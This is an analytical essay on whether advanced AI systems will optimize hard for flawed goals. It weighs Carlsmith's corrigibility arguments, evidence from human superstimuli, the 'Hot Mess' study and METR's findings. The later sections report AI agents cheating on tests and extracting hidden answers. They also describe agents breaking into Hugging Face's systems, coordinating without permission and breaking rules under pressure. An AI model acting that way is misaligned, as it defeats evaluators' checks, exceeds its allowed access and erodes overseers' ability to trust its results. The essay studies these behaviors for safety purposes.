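Carlsmith suspects that motives like honesty tolerate more error than long-term goals do. An honest person usually rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action possible. Two honest people may disagree about what counts as a lie in strange hypothetical cases and still both be trustworthy in an unusual real one. Even if an AI did search for the most honest action by a slightly wrong standard, Carlsmith sees no general reason for that action to be a takeover. Power helps an agent achieve almost any long-term outcome, but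 it doesn't make what the agent is doing now more honest.

This is an intuition, not a proof. Carlsmith notes that nobody has given an argument for the fragility of corrigibility like the one for the fragility of value. Such an argument would have to show that two slightly different standards for action could lead to the same behavior in training, yet one would probably lead to a dangerous grab for power later. He says he is open to one.

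### The nearest route that the rules allow

An AI that searches hard for ways to achieve a result will also search for ways around any rule that stands in its way. Suppose someone tells an AI to make as much money as possible over ten years without lying. If a lie would be the easiest way to close a sale, the AI has a reason to look for a statement that misleads the customer but doesn't count as a lie. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" or "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. Adding more rules may only lead the AI to the next gap, and an AI that could not lie might still find a way to take power.

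This weakens the comparison with honest people. Even if an AI uses its concept of honesty only to filter plans, a powerful search for plans that serve its other goals will favor those that the filter wrongly allows.

Carlsmith considers this one of the two biggest problems for building corrigible AI, and thinks its seriousness depends on how many routes to power the AI has. Suppose the AI's motives have a 99 percent chance of ruling out each workable route, independently of the others. The chance that they rule out every route is 90 percent if there are ten, but less than 1 percent if there are 500. A broad rule against seizing power might close many routes at once, so the real odds could be better, but a flaw in that rule could leave many open.

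Developers can close some routes to takeover without changing the AI's motives, for example by limiting its access to computers and money. This might also make the remaining routes riskier, so fear of failure would help deter the AI. Carlsmith uses this point against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a single insatiable preference makes an AI dangerous. Such a preference would give the AI some reason to take over, but the AI's objections to the necessary actions and its fear of failing could outweigh that reason. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that takeover would have almost no downside for the AI.

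If an AI had a huge number of easy ways to take over, human-like motives might not prevent it from doing so either. Carlsmith points out that the same argument would apply to an AI with perfect human ideals of virtue, because it could look for a way to take over that was consistent with all of them.

The other problem is how much weight to give each rule. If an AI assigns a penalty of 50 points to lying, it will refuse to lie for a gain of 40 but will lie for a gain of 60. If the penalty were infinite, the AI might refuse to answer any question where there was even a tiny chance that its answer would count as a lie. Carlsmith therefore expects developers to need rules with a large but finite weight, which the AI would break if a forbidden action offered enough to outweigh them.

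Carlsmith's answer is most convincing for AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict and whose work they can check. More capable AIs would probably have more routes to power and be better at finding them. He wants people to use the intermediate AIs to find safer ways of building superintelligence, so that nobody has to rely on a superintelligence with strange and poorly understood motives not to take power.

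## Junk food, drugs and other superstimuli: the human evidence

Humans are intelligent agents whose desires evolved without a plan, so both sides of the argument over fragility use them as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares point to junk food, which satisfies tastes that once led people to nourishing meals. Junk food is a superstimulus, an exaggerated stimulus that provokes a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved. Biologists first studied superstimuli in animals, most famously in young gulls.

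### Tinbergen's gulls

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip. A newly hatched chick pecks at the spot, and the parent brings up food. In 1950, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Albert Perdeck reported showing chicks model heads and comparing how much they pecked at each. The chicks pecked unusually often at models with long, narrow bills, but they pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, which looked little like a gull.

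Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested the rod on a related species. She hatched the chicks in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent. In one experiment, 31 chicks pecked the rod an average of 21.7 times in 30 seconds and a flat card model of an adult's head 17.1 times. In another, 22 chicks pecked the rod 20.9 times and the head 10.4 times. A third experiment, which included models that combined several of the rod's features, found no significant difference between the rod and the head. Ross-Smith suspects that seeing so many attractive models made those chicks peck more at everything.

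She also added the rod's features to the model head one at a time. Three white stripes raised the average from 10.4 pecks to 17.1. A red bill raised it to 13.9, which could have been chance, and extra length or thinness made almost no difference. When she varied the rod's width from 1 to 12 millimeters, pecking peaked at about 3 to 4.5 millimeters and then declined. The chicks preferred something outside their natural experience, but not the most extreme version of every feature.

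Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod worked because a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's bill from below, where the red spot looks long and thin. But Ross-Smith's chicks pecked no more at a model of the bill's underside than at a side view. She found some support for the idea that the rod resembles the reddish, segmented worms that parents feed to young chicks. She couldn't rule out that the response was an accident of the chicks' nervous systems. The effect also varies between species. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* (1962), found that a very long, thin bill was not significantly better than a standard one at making laughing gull chicks peck.

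Tinbergen's related experiment on the color of the spot is less reliable than its fame suggests. In his original data, chicks pecked more at a black spot than a red one. He later blamed this on having shown the red model more often than the others, and adjusted his figures without repeating the experiment. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) tested his explanation with replicas of his models. Chicks did not peck most at red when they saw it more often than the other colors, but they did when they saw every model equally often. Tinbergen had guessed correctly, but a history of the study, also by ten Cate and quoted in Machteld (2013), found that later accounts departed more and more from the original data.

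### The argument from ice cream

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the idea of a response that outlives its purpose to human beings. Soares gave a short version in an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking. Humans evolved to enjoy sweet and fatty foods, and in the ancestral environment this led them to eat healthily. Then they invented fast food and Oreos. A small difference between what people were pursuing and what had helped them survive became a large one after "a technological upgrade". The argument has roughly these steps:

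1. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but it gave them tastes that tracked this only indirectly, such as a taste for sugar and fat.
2. In the environment where these tastes evolved, satisfying them usually helped people survive and reproduce.
3. Intelligence gave people new options, including products that satisfy the tastes without the benefit.
4. Training selects AIs for behavior that developers reward, and it will also give them drives that track the developers' aims only indirectly.
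5. A much more capable AI will have many new options, and the ones that best satisfy its drives will no longer serve the developers' aims.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use food to argue that nobody can predict these drives in detail. In their example, recounted in the essay *And it was surprisingly good*, aliens who knew that evolution had shaped people to seek energy-rich food might predict that people would love bear fat with honey and salt flakes. They would be unlikely to predict ice cream. The essay's writer tried the bear fat recipe and liked it, so the aliens would have been right about the general kind of food people enjoy, but wrong about the specific food that shops commonly sell.

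### Departing from evolution and going to extremes

The food example mixes two claims that need different evidence. One is that humans departed from what evolution selected for. The other is that humans push their own values to extremes they reject on reflection.

People can depart from what evolution selected for without pushing any value to an extreme. A couple who use contraception because they want a close relationship but no children have clearly done so, and they may still be entirely happy with the choice fifty years later. Someone who switches to a sugar-free drink is in a similar position, because they chose it to get the sweet taste without the energy. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and wishes they could stop has both departed from what evolution selected for and gone to an extreme that they reject.

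There is strong evidence that human behavior has departed from the reproductive success that evolution selected for. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide have about 2.25 children on average, down from 3.31 in 1990, and that more than half of all countries are below the 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. People in most of these countries are richer than their ancestors ever were, so they could raise more children if that were their main aim. But more than eight billion people are alive, so the departure has not yet been a disaster in reproductive terms. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the departure grew with technology, which is still advancing.

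Departure matters to AI developers even if nobody regrets it. Developers are in evolution's position and the AI is in the couple's, so an AI could be perfectly content with its choices and still have abandoned everything the developers wanted. But departure mainly supports the premise that an AI's values will be wrong, and is much weaker evidence of how hard an AI will optimize for those values. The contented couple chose a life they liked from a few familiar possibilities, rather than searching for the arrangement that would stimulate their feelings of affection as strongly as possible. Evidence about that kind of optimization has to come from cases where people could push a drive to its limit.

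### Food

In 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published a trial that measured how much people eat when their food is ultra-processed. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks. They ate ultra-processed food, such as packaged snacks and ready meals, for two weeks and minimally processed food for the other two, in random order. The researchers served meals matched for total calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt, and told participants to eat as much or as little as they wanted.

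People ate about 500 more calories a day (roughly 20 percent) on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on average in those two weeks and lost 0.9 kilograms in the two weeks on the other diet. Yet they did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant. They ate those meals faster, and the solid food had more calories per bite.

The trial was small and short, but it shows that the kind of food on offer can change how much people eat without their deciding to eat more. It only partly fits the idea of a superstimulus, because participants did not enjoy the food they overate any more than the other food. They were also far from maximizing how much they ate, since every meal offered more than enough food and they left some of it.

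A small daily excess adds up over years. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention measured a sample of American adults between August 2021 and August 2023 and found that 40.3 percent were obese, including 9.4 percent who were severely obese. The World Health Organization estimates that 16 percent of adults worldwide were obese in 2022, more than twice the share in 1990. Many of these people have tried to lose weight, which suggests that they eat more than they would choose to on reflection. But obesity has other causes, including inactivity, medicines and poverty, and most adults surrounded by the same products are not obese.

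### Electrodes in the brain

Electrical stimulation of the brain provides the reward without the food. James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats repeatedly pressed a lever that sent a current through an electrode in certain parts of their brains. Olds later recorded rats pressing more than 2,000 times an hour for a whole day. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose stimulation so consistently that they starved.

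The short feeding period was important to that result. When Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer let rats stimulate themselves around the clock for weeks, with food always available, the animals still ate and slept. The rats neglected everything else for a strong reward mainly when they couldn't have both.

A few people have had the same opportunity. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the device, but soon demanded it back.

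Her case is a very clear example of a person driven to an extreme that she rejected, but it does not show a person choosing that extreme by reflecting on her values. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting something from liking it, and argues that electrodes like these may produce an intense urge to press the button without much pleasure. On that interpretation, the current took over her decision-making. The case is a warning about agents whose drives can override their considered judgment, but it is weaker evidence that an agent acting on its considered judgment would look for such an electrode.

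Such cases are also very rare, and there is little demand for the surgery. This is some evidence for Turner's view that an agent need not want whatever would most strongly activate its own concept of a friend or partner. But brain surgery is dangerous and expensive, and no clinic offers it for pleasure, so people might not seek it even if they wanted its effects.

### Drugs

Drugs give a better test, because hundreds of millions of people have tried them. In 1994, James Anthony and colleagues analyzed a survey of about 8,000 Americans aged 15 to 54. Among people who had ever used each drug, the share who had become dependent at some point was 32 percent for tobacco, 23 percent for heroin, 17 percent for cocaine, 15 percent for alcohol and 9 percent for cannabis. In 2011, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a larger survey to estimate a user's lifetime chance of becoming dependent.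 Their estimates were 68 percent for nicotine, 23 percent for alcohol, 21 percent for cocaine and about 9 percent for cannabis.

Most people who try cocaine or alcohol do not lose control of their use, but a large share of those who try nicotine do, perhaps most. These figures leave out people who never try a drug because they fear what it would do to them. They avoid a trap they can foresee, as Turner expects capable agents to do. If everyone tried heroin, the share who became dependent might be higher.

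People who do become dependent often can't quit even when they judge that they should. In 2022, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 68 percent of American adults who smoked wanted to quit and 53 percent had tried in the past year, but only about 9 percent had recently succeeded. Yet over several decades, taxes, bans, warnings and changing social norms cut the share of American adults who smoke from about 42 percent in 1965 to less than 12 percent in 2022.

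Circumstances matter for heroin as well. Lee Robins studied American soldiers returning from Vietnam, where heroin was cheap and about one in five enlisted men had become addicted to narcotics. Only 5 percent of the addicted men became addicted again within ten months of coming home, and 12 percent relapsed even briefly within three years. They had returned to their families and jobs, and heroin was harder to get.

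### People who weaken their own appetites

Many people now take drugs to reduce a drive they think is too strong. Semaglutide, sold for weight loss as Wegovy, imitates a gut hormone that makes people feel full. John Wilding and colleagues published a trial in 2021 in which 1,961 overweight or obese adults received weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo, along with advice on diet and exercise. After 68 weeks, the semaglutide group had lost an average of 14.9 percent of their weight and the placebo group 2.4 percent.

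By 2025, about 12 percent of American adults told the polling company Gallup that they had taken drugs of this type to lose weight, up from about 6 percent early in 2024. Gallup also estimated, from the heights and weights people reported, that adult obesity had fallen from 39.9 percent in 2022 to 37.0 percent. These surveys can't show how much of the fall the drugs caused.

People who take semaglutide to reduce their appetite are acting on other values, such as health, against one of their own drives. An agent that only maximized tasty food would never take a drug that made it want less. This counts against the idea that a capable agent with a strong drive will use its intelligence to satisfy that drive. But the correction is fragile. In a follow-up to one semaglutide trial, participants regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year of stopping treatment. The drugs also arrived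 decades after obesity began to rise. Humanity survived that delay, but there might not be time to correct an error by a powerful AI.

People who take semaglutide are bringing their behavior closer to their own considered values, not trying to leave more descendants, which is what evolution selects for. An AI that corrected its drives in the same way would move toward what it valued on reflection, which might be no closer to what its developers wanted. Human self-correction is therefore good evidence that intelligent agents can restrain a single drive, but it doesn't show that they return to the aim of the process that made them.

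### Who designs the stimulus

People rarely design the superstimuli that tempt them most. A snack company can test hundreds of recipes and keep the ones that sell best, so its customers' appetites guide a search that the company carries out. Ross-Smith mentions a similar case in nature, the common cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Its chicks have large, colorful mouths and intense begging calls that stimulate the host parents more than their own chicks do.

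These cases show that a strong search for something that exploits a fixed drive will find it, but not that the agent with the drive will do the searching. If AIs hold values in the way Turner describes, the danger would come mostly from outsiders searching for ways to exploit those values.

Soares instead says that "we" invented fast food, as though humanity were a single agent that first had the taste and then found the product. This is partly right, because the companies exist only because customers pay them, and cooks were making cakes long before there were food laboratories. A powerful AI might also be both customer and company, with its own drives and the ability to design whatever satisfies them. But the separation between the two still matters. If customers could design snacks equally well, some would make more tempting ones, and others would make food that they could easily stop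 eating. The demand for semaglutide, which reduces appetite, suggests that many people would want the second kind.

### Limited power and other people

People might show restraint only because they lack options. Most people can't rewrite their own brains, they run out of money, and their stomachs fill up. The case of the woman with the electrode gives some support to Shah's suspicion about what people would do to themselves if they could. If so, human moderation is weak evidence of how an AI that could do almost anything would behave.

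The opposing argument is that rich people have far more options than their ancestors did, yet few spend their fortunes on a single pleasure. They buy houses, start charities, compete with each other and worry about their children, because their many desires limit one another. This suggests that having more options doesn't narrow people's aims, but it doesn't show that their consumption is limited. A person with many desires may still want more of nearly everything, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect of an AI.

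Much of the restraint on people also comes from other people. The falling number of smokers and the soldiers' recovery both depended on laws, families or the supply of drugs. No one could enforce such limits on an AI that was much more powerful than everyone else, but developers could restrain a supervised AI more tightly than any government restrains a smoker. People also vary in their weaknesses, so a drug that addicts one user in six leaves the other five able to help, whereas copies of a single AI would lack that variety.

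### Training compared with evolution

The argument from ice cream also depends on AI training resembling evolution in the ways that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the comparison in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book. They write that modern AI developers are in a position more like that of natural selection than that of an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. Developers push an AI to find internal strategies that produce the right behavior, without knowing what those strategies are.

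Carlsmith points out that evolution could not have given early humans a desire to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. It had to use concepts and sensations they did have, such as sweetness. Language models, by contrast, learn from vast amounts of human writing before developers train them to be assistants, so they probably have concepts like honesty and helpfulness early enough for training to build on them. Carlsmith accepts that an AI could understand honesty perfectly and not care about it, but he claims that having the concept makes caring about it more likely.

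Developers also have more control than evolution did, because they can choose the situations an AI meets in training, look for bad behavior and train it again. Paul Christiano has suggested that selective breeding is a better comparison. He thinks that if careful and friendly people bred animals for both intelligence and friendliness, and kept checking their friendliness as they became smarter, it might last until the animals were far more capable than humans are now. Dogs offer modest support, since breeders have made them much friendlier to people than wolves are. But nobody has bred a dog that could deceive its breeder about its temperament, as a scheming AI might deceive its developers.

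Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that any method of growing a superintelligence will probably run into complications, including methods with no parallel in nature, so their case does not depend on a close match with biology. This protects their conclusion from Carlsmith's and Christiano's objections, but it also makes the human example weaker evidence. If the details of evolution don't matter, ice cream illustrates the prediction but does little to confirm it. The critical essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains more broadly that the book offers theoretical arguments and parables where readers would expect evidence.

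## How hard current AI systems push their objectives

An AI that optimizes hard for a wrong objective should fail in the same way each time, because it keeps pursuing the same wrong result, while an AI that doesn't pursue an objective consistently should fail differently from one attempt to the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic, used this difference to study how current models fail.

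### Consistent and inconsistent errors

They gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose a pupil will score 70 percent on an exam. One tutor always predicts 76, while another predicts 64 half the time and 76 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 36, but the first tutor's is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues measured the share of error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first tutor and 1 for the second.

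The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems with automatic tests, and questions about safety, such as how a model would react to being disconnected.

Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. Differences between questions can't explain that result, but the model's reasoning might have gone wrong first and made the attempt longer. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess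 paper* argues that Hägele and colleagues' experiments do not establish their conclusion.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. Squared bias and variance can both shrink while variance becomes a larger share of the error. If a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a large one has 20 and 30, the total error halves but variance's share rises from 40 to 60 percent.

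### Networks trained to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to copy an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The surface curved about 50 times more sharply in some directions than in others, which makes the lowest point harder to reach. Given the optimizer's current position, each network learned to predict the next step, writing the numbers out as text. In testing, each network had to continue from its own predictions.

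Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Their remaining errors on this task came more from inconsistency than from a wrong aim. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

But every training example came from an optimizer with the right objective. If the optimizer had headed for a slightly different point, larger networks would presumably have learned to reach that point more reliably. The experiment therefore shows how well networks copy an objective, but it doesn't show what happens when developers give them a flawed one.

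### Why inconsistent errors may not be reassuring

Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence from the models and tasks they tested points more to inconsistency than to strong optimization, but it is harder to extend to future systems.

Systematic error can grow even as variance makes up a larger share of total error. Suppose a model's squared bias and variance are both 1 on a short task, but 4 and 16 on a long one. The squared bias has quadrupled, while variance's share of the error has risen from 50 to 80 percent.

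*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raises a related objection, that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 could still pursue goals against people's interests. A co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any wrong goal would vary between copies of the model and over time. This is fair if errors are similar in every situation. But a model could face 10,000 situations, make small random errors in 9,999 of them with a variance of 0.01 each, and always take the same harmful action in the remaining one, with an error of 1. Variance would then account for 99 percent of the total error, although the consistent failure may matter most.

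The measure also depends on what counts as an error. In the programming tasks, a model's error was the share of automatic tests its code failed, so a model that tricked every test would have had no error. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious flaws of this kind. They worry that if developers train a model on a badly specified objective, the resulting systematic error will come to dominate as the model improves. The argument from fragility is about that case, so the paper does little to weaken it.

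Another objection in the critique is that the paper assumes AIs won't scheme. The author answered that a schemer would consistently produce an outcome people did not want, which would count as bias. But the test would detect that bias only if it included a situation in which the AI acted on its hidden goal.

In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the Hot Mess team accepted some of the criticism. One author agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, since a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent in this sense. The same author agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence, and the team revised its blog post. They still disagree with the critic about the effect of size, and an author pointed out that inconsistency clearly rose with intelligence in two of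 three settings. One was the imitation optimizer, and the other was a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of AI models, animals, humans and organizations. The third setting, which tested language models on ordinary questions, gave mixed results.

Variance may also be easier to remove than bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If a model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 16, averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 1, and most of the remaining error comes from bias. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, because an agent can't undo one attempt and try again. But where developers can correct random errors, they may end up with a more consistent system that still makes systematic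 errors.

### Pushing on a test score

Some models have tried very hard to pass tests, sometimes by cheating. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the estimate depended on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

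| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. The gap between them does not measure how hard the model optimizes either, since the model might have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. But METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of setup. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

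The model used different exploits in different tasks and used some early submissions to gather information for later ones, which is evidence of strong optimization for a flawed measure. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat.

METR found it reassuring that the cheating was fairly open, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR would be more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, since they might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

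In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, not stealing the answers. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks and wanted the scorer to pass them anyway. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that learning how to trick the scorer was the motive the agents gave most often in their written reasoning.

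This is the strongest evidence here that current systems sometimes optimize hard. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined it to get information that might help them pass a test, much like the tutor who steals exam papers. Passing the test was a narrow objective, though, and Greenblatt reports that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people.

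Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and METR found a general inclination to help peers, so not every agent was simply maximizing its own score. Some of the helpers may have given up little, since recruiters looked for agents that were running out of resources for their own tasks. METR's analysis also covers only agents that joined in unauthorized communication, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so we can't infer from it how a typical agent would behave.

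### Going to extremes without optimizing

An agent can also drive a quantity to an extreme without trying to maximize anything. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models could keep simple quantities in balance. They ran four tests, each with ten runs of 100 steps:

- **One target:** keep a single quantity near a set level while it fluctuates at random.
- **Two targets:** do the same for two independent quantities.
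- **Sustainability:** harvest a resource without preventing it from growing back.
- **Diminishing returns:** divide a limited amount between two goods, each of which becomes less valuable as the total grows.

After each step, the model received the new quantities and its reward. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small models from 2024, mostly managed one target but had trouble with two. They often did well at first, then pushed one quantity far past its target and neglected the other.

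In one run, GPT-4o mini had let the second quantity rise about 300 units above its target by step 31. It then added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept adding larger amounts with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 units, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. In the test with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku moved from splitting ten units evenly between the two goods to 6 and 4, then 7 and 3, until it was giving all ten to the first good. It did this until the end of the run, when the totals were 1,076 and 154.

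Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimizers, but the model in the first example was not maximizing its reward, which fell as the quantity moved away from its target. The regular sequences look more like a habit of continuing a pattern, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest as an explanation. They also suggest that the models might fall back on unlimited maximization when confused, have trouble tracking two objectives, or drift into an internal state that resembles stress or boredom.

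The experiments do not show which explanation is right, and a single explanation may not cover every case. In another run, GPT-4o mini overshot by adding three or four units at a time, with no obvious pattern. In the diminishing-returns test, a hint about the need for balance improved results, but some runs still failed. The paper gives examples of failures but no overall rates, and newer models may do better. Even so, the paper shows that an AI can produce a result as extreme as a maximizer's through something close to habit. In that case, limiting the AI's search would not prevent the problem.

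### Pursuing an assigned goal

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. For example, if a model's results on separate parts of a task imply that it could complete the whole task 80 percent of the time, but it does so only 60 percent of the time, the shortfall suggests that it is not using its full abilities. Most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed by this standard, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference.

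Newer models can pursue an assigned goal for a long time. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues put six agents in charge of the farms, roasters and shops in a simulated coffee trade. Each tried to maximize its own net income over 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. Their ranking does not show how close either model came to the best possible result, or whether it would have pursued income without being told to.

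*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tests AI agents in economic settings where a goal conflicts with a rule, such as having to control labor costs while respecting a minimum wage. Every model broke some safety rules, although the amount varied widely between models and settings. Some agents that complied at first stopped doing so under sustained pressure. The pressure might have led them to search harder for ways to meet the goal, or they might have lost track of the rule, as the models in *BioBlue* lost track of a target. The violations alone are not enough to tell whether the cause was strong optimization or inconsistency.

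In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), agents played investors who chose internet memes to promote, some of them harmful. A moderator could remove harmful memes and penalize the agents that chose them. Agents still chose harmful memes at a high rate in the rounds after a removal, although ethical agents finished higher overall. An agent good at maximizing its standing would probably have changed its approach. The result looks more like habit or poor learning than strong optimization, unless harmful memes still seemed worth the penalty.

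Language models are also fairly weak at search when they have to do it themselves. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) gave language models and classical search programs the same 1,608 attempts to find the lowest values of mathematical functions. The language models, which included GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4, did substantially worse, and their results generally declined as the number of variables grew. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) found that models tend to stay close to a promising solution. This strategy worked on functions with many good low points but failed on physical tasks where the best solution was isolated.

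These results fit Millidge's view that language models rely mainly on learned responses. But an agent that can write and run programs can use a standard optimizer to search for it, or many copies can divide the work among them, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. Tests of a single model's own search may therefore underestimate how hard a whole system can optimize.

### Reward hacking as a goal or a habit

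A model may cheat on tests because its goal is a passing score and it looks for whatever will achieve one. Or training may have rewarded particular actions, such as looking for hidden answers, and the model may repeat them in similar situations without having the score as a goal. The second explanation fits Turner's account of what reward does to a policy.

A model that aims at the score will find new exploits as it becomes more capable. If a model is instead acting from habit, it should be safer in situations unlike its training, and developers could weaken the habit by no longer rewarding it.

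An experiment could help distinguish a model that aims at the score from one that acts from habit. Suppose training often rewarded a model for opening a file that contained the expected answers. Researchers could give it new tasks in which the file is still there, tell it truthfully that using the file will now make it fail, and leave open another exploit unlike any it met in training. A model that aimed at the score would stop using the file and look for another way to pass, while a model acting from habit would often keep using it. The researchers could first check that the model understood by asking it which actions would lead to a pass.

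The answer might still be a matter of degree. A model could learn a very general habit, such as finding out how the scorer works whenever a task seems impossible. That habit would often lead to the same behavior as a goal of passing.

The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence that the agents were pursuing a goal. They had found a way to produce the expected answers, but they gave it up and looked for other cheats because they thought the scorer would disqualify them for getting the answers improperly. OpenAI had apparently not included such a check, so the cheat they gave up would have worked. A simple habit of submitting any available answer would not explain why they gave it up.

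Other evidence fits habit better than careful planning. The agents worried about how their actions would look to the scorer but not about their written reasoning, although a scorer with full access would see both. METR suggests they may have learned this lack of concern in training, since OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning. An agent thinking carefully about how to pass would probably have worried about both.

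Cheating may also depend on a model's internal state. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Gupta) quotes a 2026 Anthropic study that found that internal activity associated with desperation helped cause a model to cheat after it had repeatedly failed software tests. Failure might trigger a habit of cheating, or the model might have a goal and turn to cheating once honest methods have failed.

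Training records would help show whether the agents acted out of habit or in pursuit of a goal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehavior can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it. METR's own investigation did not cover this. OpenAI has said that its agents had been communicating without permission during training since May. If attempts that involved this communication earned more reward than others, some of what happened in July may have been habit. The records would not settle the question alone, because rewarding a successful exploit could strengthen both a habit of using it and a goal of passing. But they would show which exploits a model had already learned, so researchers could test it on ones it had not encountered in training.
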